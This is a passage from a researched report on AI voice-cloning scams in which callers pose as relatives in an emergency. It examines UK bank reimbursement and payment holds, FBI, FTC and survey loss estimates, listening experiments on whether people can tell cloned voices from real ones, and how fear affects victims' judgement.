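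Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Between 2023 and 2025, annual losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. These increases total about £133 million, more than the £73 million fall. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the rule and many of them are also counted in the data that showed the fall.

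The displacement matters because family-emergency scams often use payments that the rule doesn't cover. Del Mastro wired money abroad, Sharon Brightwell gave cash to a courier, and Schildhorn's caller sent him to bitcoin kiosks. A British family in any of these situations would have no claim under the rule. The evaluation's main results also cover every kind of APP scam, including fake investments and goods that never arrive, so they don't show whether fewer families paid a false ransom.

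### The cost of delay

Sometimes a daughter really is in a foreign hospital that wants a deposit. Let *q* be the share of held payments that are scams, *r* the share of those that the hold prevents, *L* the average loss and *D* the average cost of delaying a genuine payment. Holding payments does more good than harm if

*q* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

Suppose a scam would take $5,400, as in Del Mastro's case, and holding a scam payment prevents the loss half the time. If 1 held payment in 10 is a scam, holds are worthwhile as long as delaying a genuine payment costs less than $300 on average. If only 1 in 100 is a scam, the limit drops to about $27. Banks therefore need to choose carefully which payments to hold. A first large transfer to a stranger abroad, from a customer who seems to be taking instructions by phone, is much more worth holding than a rent payment.

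Payment delays that do little harm on average could still be disastrous in a rare emergency, so banks also need a quick way to release the money. If a member of staff or a trusted contact reaches the relative and confirms the emergency, the payment can go through at once. Most delays to genuine payments would then last about as long as a phone call. It is harder when nobody can reach the relative, but the bank could then pay the hospital or court directly after finding its number independently. In the UK, Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had added some friction to payments but saw limited evidence of serious wider harm.

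### Who should bear the responsibility

Telling families to choose a safe word costs companies nothing. It can also shift blame to the victim, since a mother who lost her savings now has to explain why she didn't ask for the word. The advice is hardest to follow for some of the people scammers prefer to target, such as a grandfather with failing memory. He might do better with a phone that has his grandchildren's photographs on its speed-dial buttons.

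The reimbursement policy gives a bank the same reason to stop a payment whether or not the customer has prepared in this way or heard of the policy. Only 24% of UK consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that it existed. Awareness matters after a scam, however, because only about half of APP scam victims ask for their money back.

So far there is little sign that guaranteed refunds make people careless, an objection banks might raise. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, and the share was lower in early 2026. That figure is imperfect evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that they found the standard of care hard to apply. However, neither the evaluation nor the regulator found that customers had become less cautious.

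Banks have a better case when they complain that other companies should share the cost. Under the UK rule, banks refund victims of calls that a carrier connected, perhaps using a voice that another company cloned, but neither of those companies owes anything. David Geale, who runs the Payment Systems Regulator, has called for "a step-change in the approach taken by tech firms and telcos". The regulator plans to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach their victims, which could help show which companies should contribute.

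## How often cloned voices are used, and what they cost

How much banks, carriers and cloning companies should spend on preventing these scams depends partly on families' losses, which nobody has measured well. Official figures for family-emergency scams are small compared with those for other fraud, but most victims never report a scam, and few can tell whether the voice they heard was cloned.

### The FBI's figures

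The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million.

Family emergency scams account for far less. In a passage on romance and confidence scams, the FBI puts losses with a likely AI connection at more than $19 million. It says this category includes grandparent or "distress" scams, in which criminals use voice cloning to mimic a loved one, and that "victims claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams."

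It isn't clear what the $5 million covers. It could be the part of the $19 million that victims lost to distress scams involving AI, which would make it about 0.6% of all AI-related losses. It could also cover every distress scam in the year's complaints, including those in which an impostor cried without using AI, in which case cloned voices would account for even less. According to prosecutors' figures, the Montreal group alone took about $7 million a year. If the FBI's $5 million covers every distress scam in the country, either losses were unusually low in 2025 or most victims didn't tell the FBI.

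News coverage can leave out this uncertainty. WFTV's *AI voice cloning scams cost victims millions* reported that victims lost more than $5 million in 2025 to scams that imitate family members with AI. It credited the security company Trend Micro for the figure, which looks very much like the FBI's.

The FBI doesn't give the number of distress complaints. If the average loss were $5,400, the amount Deborah Del Mastro and her husband sent, $5 million in losses would represent about 930 families. If the average were $15,000, as in Sharon Brightwell's case, it would represent about 330.

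The $5 million may not include virtual kidnappings. IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, and its definition of extortion includes threats of physical harm, so it could have counted a call like Del Mastro's as extortion. AI-related extortion accounted for 1,764 complaints and $2.9 million in losses. Much of that was probably sextortion (threats to publish intimate images), because IC3 received more than 75,000 reports of it that year. Even if all $2.9 million came from virtual kidnappings, adding it to the $5 million would give about $8 million, less than 1% of AI-related losses.

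The AI label is a weak measure because IC3 applies it when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The total therefore includes victims who wrongly suspect a cloned voice and misses those who don't realise they heard one. Investment losses exceeded $8 billion, but only $632 million carried the label, and the FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also appear if most investment fraud didn't use AI.

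Each complaint should have one crime type, but the types listed in the tables for AI complaints add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses. Some distress scams could be among the remaining 8,868 complaints and $95 million.

None of this shows whether cloned-voice scams are growing. The 2025 report was the first to give AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier year to compare it with. The closest available measure is the number of complaints about romance and confidence scams, a category that includes grandparent scams. Such complaints from people aged 60 and over rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025, but complaints of all kinds from that age group rose by 37%.

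### The FTC's figures

The FTC received more than 1 million reports of impostor scams in 2025. People reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams, nearly three times as much as in 2020.

Very little of the money lost to imposter scams may have gone to fake relatives. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) also counts scams by people posing as romantic partners, government officials, well-known businesses and technical-support staff in this category. In 2025, business imposters took nearly $1 billion and government imposters about $920 million, but the FTC's announcement gave no separate figure for relatives. About four in five people who reported an imposter scam lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026).

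When people aged 60 and over reported losing money to a phone scam in 2024, the most common kinds were business impersonation (40%), government impersonation (23%) and fake prizes (15%), according to the FTC's report on older consumers. Scams by fake relatives weren't among the top three, so they made up at most about 15% of those reports.

The National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) lists family and friend impostors as a separate category in a small American dataset of 1,376 complaints to the League's website, Fraud.org. The category ranked eighth, with 1.62% of complaints (about 22), a slightly lower share than in 2024. The median loss was $434.

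In the same data, the share of complaints about family and friend impostors rose by 169% among people whom scammers first contacted offline, and the median loss was $4,950. But these complaints made up only 2.33% of the offline total and came from fewer than 20 people, so a handful of extra complaints could produce that increase. The League also warns that its complainants are not a representative sample of fraud victims.

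British data don't fill the gap, because the main results of the UK reimbursement evaluation don't count family-emergency scams separately.

### What surveys can measure

Surveys can reach victims who never filed a report. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a study with the Stop Scams Alliance, surveyed 5,173 American adults from a panel Gallup had recruited mainly by dialling random phone numbers. About 6% said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup estimated total losses at $68 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The interval is wide because a few very large losses strongly affect the average.

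In a Gallup survey of 472 people whose households had lost money to a scammer, 12% (about 57 people) said the scam involved AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. This is the best available survey figure on AI in scams, but the question covered AI of any kind, not just cloned voices, and Gallup points out that victims may find AI hard to detect. Only 15% of the scams began with a phone call, and the scammers most often posed as technical support, bank staff, officials or financial advisers.

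Even a survey this careful would struggle to count something as rare as a successful cloned-voice scam. Suppose 10,000 Americans lost money to one in a year. With 267 million adults in the country, the number Gallup could expect to find in its sample is

5,173 × 10,000 / 267,000,000 ≈ 0.2

When very few people have had an experience, a few mistaken survey answers can outnumber the true ones. If 1% of respondents wrongly believed they had been victims, about 52 people in the sample would say yes, and the projected total would be 2.7 million victims instead of 10,000.

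This helps explain the much higher numbers from security companies. In McAfee's 2023 survey of seven countries, 10% of adults said they had encountered an AI voice scam themselves, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. Those people couldn't reliably tell whether software had produced the voice. Some may have heard an ordinary impostor, or a recorded sales call that sounded artificial. McAfee also counted people who had encountered a scam without losing money.

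The wording of a question matters just as much as who answers it. Gallup got very different percentages from the same adults, depending on what it asked:

| Experience | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| A relative outside the household has ever lost money to a scam | 44% |
| Scammers try to contact them at least once a day | 41% |
| They have ever lost money to a scam | 24% |
| They or someone in their household fell for a scam in 2025 | 10% |
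| They personally fell for a scam in 2025 | 6% |

A survey question about other people can count a single case many times, because a dozen relatives of one victim could each answer yes.

Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) cites research in which one in three people who "engage" with AI-powered voice calls lost money, with average losses of over $18,000 across six countries. The loss rate depends heavily on what counts as engaging. If people who hang up at once don't count, the rate will look high even when most calls fail. The average loss can also be far above what a typical victim loses. In Gallup's survey, the average loss per scam was $5,578 but the median was $500.

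McAfee and Trend Micro sell protection against scams, so they benefit when people worry about scams. That is a reason to see the full survey questions and sampling methods before relying on their figures, though the figures may still be accurate.

### Allowing for scams nobody reports

The FBI's $5 million figure certainly leaves out some losses. To estimate how much fraud goes unreported, the FTC used a study that compared the customer records from nine of its court cases with complaints about the same companies. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% had in cases where it was larger.

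Dividing the reported loss by the reporting rate gives an estimate of the true loss:

$5 million / 0.067 ≈ $75 million

$5 million / 0.02 = $250 million

The higher estimate is hard to defend for family-emergency scams, because the 2.0% rate comes from cases with small losses. Someone who lost $80 to a misleading subscription has little reason to file a complaint. Callers who demand bail or ransom usually want thousands of dollars, so their victims have more reason to report the loss.

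The 6.7% rate may not fit family-emergency scams either. The FTC's cases involved companies, and some customers may have taken a long time to realise they had been deceived, or never realised. A mother who has paid a ransom learns the truth as soon as she reaches her daughter, and may go straight to the police. But she might tell only the local police, or be too ashamed to tell anyone. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so they are little guide to the largest family-emergency losses.

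Gallup found higher reporting rates. Victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and 20% when the loss was $2,000 or more. These rates are based on few people and include reports made only to the FTC, so fewer victims would have told the FBI. The division above also has a problem, because people report large losses more often than small ones, so the share of money that victims report is probably higher than the share of victims who report.

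| Assumed reporting rate | Basis | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | FTC's most cautious assumption, for losses of $10,000 or more | $5 million |
| 20% | Gallup, for losses of $2,000 or more | $25 million |
| 6.7% | FTC cases with average losses above $1,000 | $75 million |
| 2.0% | FTC cases with average losses below $1,000 | $250 million |

The FTC estimates that fraud cost older Americans between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on how often it assumes people report large losses.

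All four estimates in the table also assume that the whole $5 million was lost to scams that used cloned voices. If only half of it was, and the distress figure leaves out no victims of clones, the $75 million falls to about $37 million. Counting victims who heard a clone but never mentioned AI would raise the estimate again. Even $250 million is well under half of the $632 million that people reported losing to AI-related investment fraud, and that figure doesn't include losses that investment victims didn't report.

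### Are the victims mainly old?

Older people are not more likely than younger people to be victims of fraud in general, although the name "grandparent scam" suggests that they are. Gallup found similar rates of victimisation across age groups. In the FTC's 2024 data, people in their twenties reported losing money in 44% of their fraud reports, compared with 24% for people in their seventies. Older people also reported losing money less often relative to their share of the population.

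When older people do lose money, they lose more. The median loss in 2024 was $417 for people in their twenties and $1,650 for people aged 80 and over. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the FBI's AI-related complaints but accounted for 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. Most of that money probably went to fake investments rather than to callers posing as grandchildren.

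Older people may well make up a larger share of victims in family-emergency scams than in other fraud. People aged 60 and over filed 44% of the FBI's romance and confidence complaints and suffered 63% of the losses, although that category combines romance scams with grandparent scams. According to the FTC, people over 80 lose money to phone scams far more often than to scams that reach them any other way. The Montreal callers had lists of people's ages, so they could choose older targets.

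But a scammer who claims to hold someone's child has to call a parent, and the parent of a teenager may be in her forties. Jennifer DeStefano's daughter, for example, was 15. The FBI says distress scams are also evolving to imitate other relatives and close friends. None of these sources publishes the ages of distress-scam victims separately, so they don't show what share are old.

Someone else filed about 16% of the FTC reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Isolated older people who have no one to file a report for them may be missing from the data.

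### What the losses mean for prevention

If the true cost of cloned-voice scams is around $75 million a year, consent checks can prevent only a modest amount of family-emergency fraud. In the earlier example where checks stopped 40% of cloned-voice calls, they would save about $30 million a year, assuming that the stopped calls were as costly as the rest and that the callers didn't go back to using human impostors. In the example where most criminals had other tools, they would save $1.5 million.

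Other crimes may provide a stronger financial reason to restrict cloning tools than family scam calls do. The FBI describes fraudulent investment clubs that use synthetic videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives, and says criminals can use a cloned voice to request a company payment. A check that prevented misuse of a relative's voice would also protect executives. The FBI doesn't separate cloned voices from other uses of AI in these frauds, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

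Low numbers of cloned-voice calls are a bigger problem for automatic warnings, because the rarer the fakes are, the larger the share of alerts that will be false. The earlier calculation for detectors assumed that 1 call in 10,000 contained a fake voice. If every American adult answered one call a day, that would mean nearly 10 million fakes a year. The real number could be much lower.

The case for payment delays and duties on phone carriers depends much less on how common cloning is, because these measures also work against impostors who use their own voices. A carrier that turns away a criminal customer may stop calls from fake banks and fake tax officials as well as fake grandchildren, so the relevant total for losses is closer to the FTC's $3.5 billion.

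The financial benefit of a safe word is tiny for the average family, since $75 million a year is 28 cents per American adult. Choosing a word is still reasonable because it takes a few minutes and costs nothing, and the rare family that needs it could save thousands of dollars. Dollar figures also leave out the harm a call does to people who pay nothing, such as DeStefano.

### Finding out whether a voice was cloned

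Better statistics would require finding out whether victims heard a cloned voice. People who call a voice "cloned" are often assuming that it was. A brief from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2025) describes the grandparent scam as one in which criminals call with AI-generated voice clones, but prosecutors described the Montreal scheme without mentioning AI.

The most direct way to measure how often scammers use cloned voices would be to record many family-emergency calls and have forensic specialists examine them. Few victims record these calls, so researchers would have to arrange recording beforehand. They could recruit households that agree to have calls from unknown numbers recorded, where the law allows it, and ask relatives for samples of their real voices. Because these scams are rare, the project would need very many households or help from phone carriers. Police could add recordings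 from victims who happened to make one, but those victims may not be typical.

The specialists would make mistakes too. They could measure their error rates by testing themselves on known clones and known human impostors, all crying and all sent through ordinary phone lines. They could then correct the result:

true share of clones = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

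Suppose they examine 500 scam calls and flag 24% as cloned. If their method catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of human voices, the corrected share is

(0.24 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 22%

With 500 calls, chance alone could move that figure by about four percentage points either way. Repeating the study every year would show whether the share was rising.

The FBI could improve its own figures much more cheaply. On its complaint form, it could ask whether the caller posed as a relative or claimed to be holding one captive, whether the victim recognised the voice, and whether a recording exists. IC3 could then publish the number of family-emergency complaints, including virtual kidnappings, with the victims' ages and losses. The answers would show how many families reported hearing a voice they knew and which of them had a recording for a specialist to examine, though they wouldn't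 prove that any particular voice was a clone.

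## Whether people can hear that a relative's voice is fake

Deborah Del Mastro, Gary Schildhorn and Jennifer DeStefano would all say yes if the FBI asked whether they recognised the caller's voice. The value of that answer as evidence depends on whether parents can tell their child's voice from a clone. Researchers have tested hundreds of people on clones of strangers' voices, and most do poorly, but hardly anyone has been tested on the voice of their own son or daughter.

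### Two separate judgements

Reports about voice clones often merge two judgements, whether a human is speaking and whether the speaker is a particular person. An impostor who phones a parent in tears is plainly human but isn't their daughter. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) had listeners rate clones from three systems in separate tasks for naturalness and similarity. They note that clones often reproduce the pitch movements of human speech poorly. Flat pitch could make a clone sound artificial even if it still sounds like the person it copies.

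A scammer with a clone needs the mother to accept the voice on both counts, though only for a few seconds.

### Clones of strangers

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested both judgements with the voices of 220 Americans. Farid is the computer scientist who doubted in 2023 that software could imitate a terrified child. The researchers cloned each voice with ElevenLabs' instant service from two of the speaker's recordings. The clips they played averaged about five seconds.

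Researchers played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips in each pair contained different words, and the researchers didn't tell participants that some voices might be synthetic.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers from the median listener |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
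| Real recordings of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

On average, listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two different speakers, even though software had paired each speaker with the most similar voice it could find, so they weren't simply answering "same" to everything. The clones did raise some doubt. While 59% of listeners answered "same" for every genuine pair, only 27% did so for every pair that included a clone.

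Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. About one in five listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

These figures show how much a listener's opinion is worth as evidence. Listeners judged 67.4% of real voices to be real, but also 39.2% of clones, which gives a likelihood ratio of

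0.674 / 0.392 ≈ 1.7

An attentive listener's impression that a voice is real should therefore less than double the odds that it is.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller difference. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones of the same people, each reading one sentence. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human.

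### Measuring a listener's sensitivity

Percentages like these partly reflect how readily people call any voice human. Psychologists separate that habit from the ability to hear a difference with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of real voices that a listener calls human, and *F* is the share of clones they call human. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Calling 84% of real voices human doesn't by itself show that a listener can tell them from clones. If the listener also calls 84% of clones human, their d′ is z(*H*) − z(*F*) = 1 − 1 = 0. If they call only 16% of clones human, it is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

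For the 80 voices in the British experiment,

d′ = z(0.62) − z(0.58) ≈ 0.305 − 0.202 ≈ 0.10

This was not significantly different from zero. Lavan and colleagues repeated the test with 50 new listeners, who judged 70% of clones and 72% of real voices to be human. The average d′ was 0.13, which was significantly different from zero but still tiny. The same calculation on Barrington and colleagues' averages gives about 0.7.

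Editing may explain part of the gap between the two teams' results. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real recordings and the clones, and listeners may need those details to tell the two apart. In the American experiment, the six clips that everyone classified correctly were all real, and they contained mouth clicks, "ums" and background noise.

Good fakes also make real voices less believable. The British listeners judged 81% of the 40 real recordings to be human when the fakes were generic AI voices, which were easier to spot, but only 62% when the fakes were clones. Publicity about cloning could similarly lead some parents to doubt a child who really is in trouble.

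Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024. Cloning software has improved since then, so listeners would probably do no better today.

### Scam scripts in generic voices

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, in which a human and an AI voice each delivered four scripts in both a calm and an urgent tone. Average accuracy was 37.5%, which the researchers describe as worse than chance.

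That description is unfair to the listeners, because they could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as a mistake. Someone who answered "unsure" to a quarter of the clips and guessed at random on the rest would also average 37.5%. The d′ value is a better guide, and it was close to zero.

"Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. Many listeners said they took emotion as a sign of a real person, which would help a scammer who plays a clip of someone crying. With so few clips and listeners, though, the difference between urgent and calm clips could easily be due to chance.

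The AI voices were two generic ones from the company Play.ht, and the scripts were about a bank account, a tax office, a lottery and a game-show prize. The experiment can therefore help show whether a scam caller sounds human, but not whether a mother would mistake a clone of her daughter's voice for the real one.

### Voices that listeners know

A mother who has listened to her daughter for 37 years has an advantage over all these listeners. Lavan and colleagues point out that people form detailed, robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone close to the speaker. They based this argument on research into natural voices and did not test it on clones.

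The main experimental evidence that familiarity with a voice helps people spot fakes comes from Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021). In *Hello, It's Me*, they played pairs of clips to 200 people and asked whether both came from the same person. They made the fakes from 30 seconds of speech with a public version of Google's 2018 system. Listeners rejected about 50% of the fakes of unfamiliar speakers, but 80% of the fakes of Donald Trump and Michelle Obama. Hearing a stranger for up to two minutes beforehand made no difference.

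Listeners were also warier of the real Trump and Obama, however:

| Speaker | Real pairs accepted | Fakes accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90.9% | 17.3% | 2.3 |
| Famous | 76.4% | 4.1% | 2.5 |

The d′ values for familiar and unfamiliar voices, calculated here from the shares of "yes" answers, are nearly the same. Much of the apparent benefit of familiarity may therefore have come from listeners being more suspicious, not from being better at telling real voices from fake ones. The fakes of 2021 were also crude. Listeners accepted 17% of the fake strangers' voices, compared with about 80% of the clones in the 2025 American experiment.

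More recent experiments with celebrities found no benefit from knowing the voice. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 Spanish listeners on interview clips of Spanish celebrities and on clones of their voices. Accuracy was 76.7% for voices the listener knew and 73.9% for voices they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

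Familiarity with a speaker may even make a fake harder to detect. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, reported preliminary results from 120 listeners in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The listeners identified 63% of the AI-generated clips of Donald Trump, but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a YouTube presenter with a smaller following. One listener concluded that a voice must really be Trump's because the speaker sounded like an "idiot". McVean suggests that what people know about a person can distract them from how the voice sounds.

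Celebrities' voices are a poor substitute for relatives' voices in listening tests, but a teacher's voice is a little closer. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier listening studies and found that accuracy was usually between 60% and 80%. One of the exceptions was an experiment with the cloned voice of a professor whom, according to the review, the listeners knew. They recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases.

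That experiment, reported in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (Barnekow, Binder and colleagues, 2021), had 102 participants. Their 37% is hard to compare with a coin toss, because they could choose among "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" and "no idea". The clone also came from older software that needed far more speech than a scammer usually has. When the same team cloned Angela Merkel's voice, an hour of recordings was too little to produce usable speech. The result is a reason not to assume that familiarity protects people, but it gives little evidence of how well a parent would detect a modern clone.

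For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded pairs of adults who knew each other and cloned their voices. Then 47 of these participants and 47 strangers rated the recordings and clones. According to a summary by Lavan and colleagues, strangers rated clones as warmer and more competent than real recordings. When listeners knew the voice, favourable ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled it. People who know a speaker evidently compare a clone with the voice they remember, but these ratings don't measure how often that comparison would expose a scam.

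In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, due out in December 2026, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of someone the listeners knew. They wanted to find out whether listeners would attribute that person's personality to the character, so this study isn't about detection either. In one experiment, 17 students heard 14 seconds of their lecturer's cloned voice. In the other, 65 followers of two social-media creators heard 43 seconds of the cloned voice of the creator they knew better.

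Personality carried over very little, but in the second experiment many listeners recognised the voice, and they often noted how it differed from the original. People can evidently hear flaws in a clone and still know whom it is meant to be. On the phone, a mother might blame the same flaws on panic or a bad line. These listeners knew they were judging an animated character, and its stiff face distracted many of them. Kuch and colleagues did not test family members or close friends, and say the effects may differ for them.

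### When nobody warns the listener

People in most of these experiments knew they were judging a voice, but Wenger and colleagues also tested people who hadn't been told. They interviewed 14 computer-science students over Zoom with the cameras off, and one of the two interviewers spoke only through synthetic clips of his or her own voice. No student showed any suspicion. All 14 answered this interviewer's questions, visited a website when asked and gave the interviewer their student ID number.

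An excuse seems to have mattered a great deal. The real interviewer told ten of the students that the other interviewer was unwell, and none of them later reported noticing anything odd, while all four students who had not heard this excuse did. If the excuse had made no difference, the chance that those four would be the ones to notice was 1 in 1,001. The caller's question about panic attacks could have worked in the same way on Del Mastro. But half of the students did not know the fake interviewer's real voice well enough to call it even slightly familiar.

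*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2025) describes a study much closer to a real scam. The researchers, who also ran the experiment on spoken phone warnings, recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found that the cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Participants in both roles thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency, and saw no immediate defence except a codeword.

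The experiment shows that a clone can deceive someone who knows the speaker personally. Only seven people received a call, too few for a reliable success rate. Even if all seven had complied, the 95% confidence interval would run from 59% to 100%. The calls also combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some recipients might have believed a human impostor who called from the same number.

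### What a phone call takes away

A parent on the phone hears less detail in a voice than most of these listeners did. A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, although many newer calls carry more. The British clips could contain frequencies up to about 11,000 hertz, and the American ones up to about 22,000. A narrow line removes much of the hiss in breaths and "s" sounds, and compression alters what remains. This hides some of a clone's flaws, and the parent can blame others on the connection, since real relatives also sound odd on a bad line.

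Background noise doesn't help much either. Listeners mentioned it 79 times when Barrington and colleagues asked how they had decided, but the amount of noise had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers advise people to ignore it and concentrate on the voice.

In the American experiment, listeners were better at telling real voices from synthetic ones when clips were longer or unscripted. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so it isn't clear whether length or the lack of a script mattered more. López-Jareño and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 66.0% accuracy for interviews and 55.1% for audiobooks.

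Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the speaker talking. This works only if the scammer keeps the cloned voice on the line.

None of the experiments tested crying. Sobbing might expose a clone because it involves large changes in pitch. But a mother may hardly ever have heard her grown daughter sob, so she would have little to compare it with. The review *Flexible voices* found that even real voices are hard to match across different kinds of vocal sound.

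Older people may find it harder to tell that a voice is fake. Lavan and colleagues cite research in which older adults were worse than younger ones at detecting AI-generated speech. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age, but their listeners were only 35 on average.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could recruit 200 parents, each with an adult child who agrees to help. They would record each child talking normally and acting distressed, then clone the child's voice from the kind of clip people post online. Acted crying would be far closer to real crying than anything tested so far, though not the same.

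Each parent would hear clips a few seconds long over an ordinary phone line. Some clips would be of the child, some of the clone, and some of a stranger with a similar voice. After each clip, the parent would say whether it was their child and whether it was a real person or AI. Someone who had never met the child would listen to a short sample of the child's voice and then judge the same clips. Comparing their answers with the parent's would show how much familiarity helps.

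The most important comparison would be between real and cloned clips of the child in distress. If parents accepted 95% of the real clips and 10% of the clones, d′ would be about 2.9, and listening for a fake would be a useful defence. If they accepted 80% and 70%, d′ would be about 0.3, and families would do better to ignore their impressions of the voice and call back. With 200 parents, chance would shift each percentage by no more than about seven points.

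This would still measure parents when they are most alert. In a second stage, parents would agree to receive a surprise call within the next six months, in which the caller would make a harmless request, such as texting back a particular word. The researchers would randomly assign each parent to hear either the clone or a human impostor, calling from either the child's number or an unknown one. Comparing the four groups would show how much the clone increases compliance when the call comes from a trusted number, and how often an impostor succeeds without a cloned voice.

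## What fear does to judgement during the call

Unlike the listeners in those experiments, Jennifer DeStefano and Deborah Del Mastro each believed that her child was about to die. Both women seem sensible, which raises the question of whether a sensible parent who has heard of these scams can still check the story while she is terrified. A psychological theory predicts that she will struggle, but experiments testing it only partly support it.

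### The theory of visceral influence

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) attributes people's knowingly acting against their own interests to "visceral factors", which include hunger, pain, drug cravings and strong emotions such as fear. These feelings are usually unpleasant, and they change how much a person wants other things. As a feeling grows, attention narrows to whatever would relieve it, to the present moment and to oneself. At low strength this does little harm. A slightly sleepy person just leaves work early, but an extremely sleepy driver can fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

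In Loewenstein's model, the value a person places on an option depends on the option itself, the strength of her feeling and the delay before she experiences that feeling. He compared this value, which her behaviour reveals, with the value she would consider to be in her own interest. The gap between them widens as a current feeling gets stronger, but there is hardly any gap for a feeling she only expects to have later. When a feeling is strong enough, people will give up almost any amount of other goods for a little of whatever brings relief.

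People also underestimate how much a future feeling will change their behaviour. Loewenstein cites a 1984 study in which most of the pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth, but most changed their minds once labour began, including women who had given birth before. A father who reads about scam calls while calm and resolves to hang up on one may similarly underestimate how much fear will affect what he does.

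Langenderfer and Shimp applied this idea to scams in 2001. *Sold a dream* (Pytel, 2018) summarises their account that victims can be so eager for a reward that they focus on the details of the transaction and miss warning signs that are obvious to others. In a virtual kidnapping, the reward is the child's safety. The theory therefore predicts that a parent will focus on the ransom amount and the driving directions, give little thought to oddities in the story, and become more critical as the fear fades.

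Loewenstein expected intense feelings to make people more selfish. That part of his theory fits these calls badly, because the parents in these cases were emptying their accounts for someone else. One could reply that paying also relieves the parent's own terror, but if every sacrifice counts as self-relief, the theory becomes very hard to prove wrong.

According to a rival idea, the elaboration likelihood model, people examine a message more carefully when it matters to them, as a call about a child in trouble does to a parent. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a 2023 review, cites some studies in which strong motivation made people more careful and others in which it made them less careful. Pytel tested the model in four experiments on a fictional predatory student loan, and the results only partly supported it.

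### Experiments on arousal

Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, had 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a rigged computer game. One group won a relatively large sum, such as $5, early in each round and then gradually lost money while boos and buzzers played. A second group lost first and then won, to applause. A third played for little or nothing, in silence. After each of the eight rounds, participants looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement the FTC had designated as misleading, then rated how much they believed one of its claims and how likely they would be to buy the product.

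The upset and excited players were more willing than the calm ones to buy the advertised items, but they didn't find the advertisements any more believable. The effect on willingness to buy did not differ significantly between the age groups. If the same thing happens during a scam call, a frightened mother might pay even though she finds the story no more convincing than she would if she were calm.

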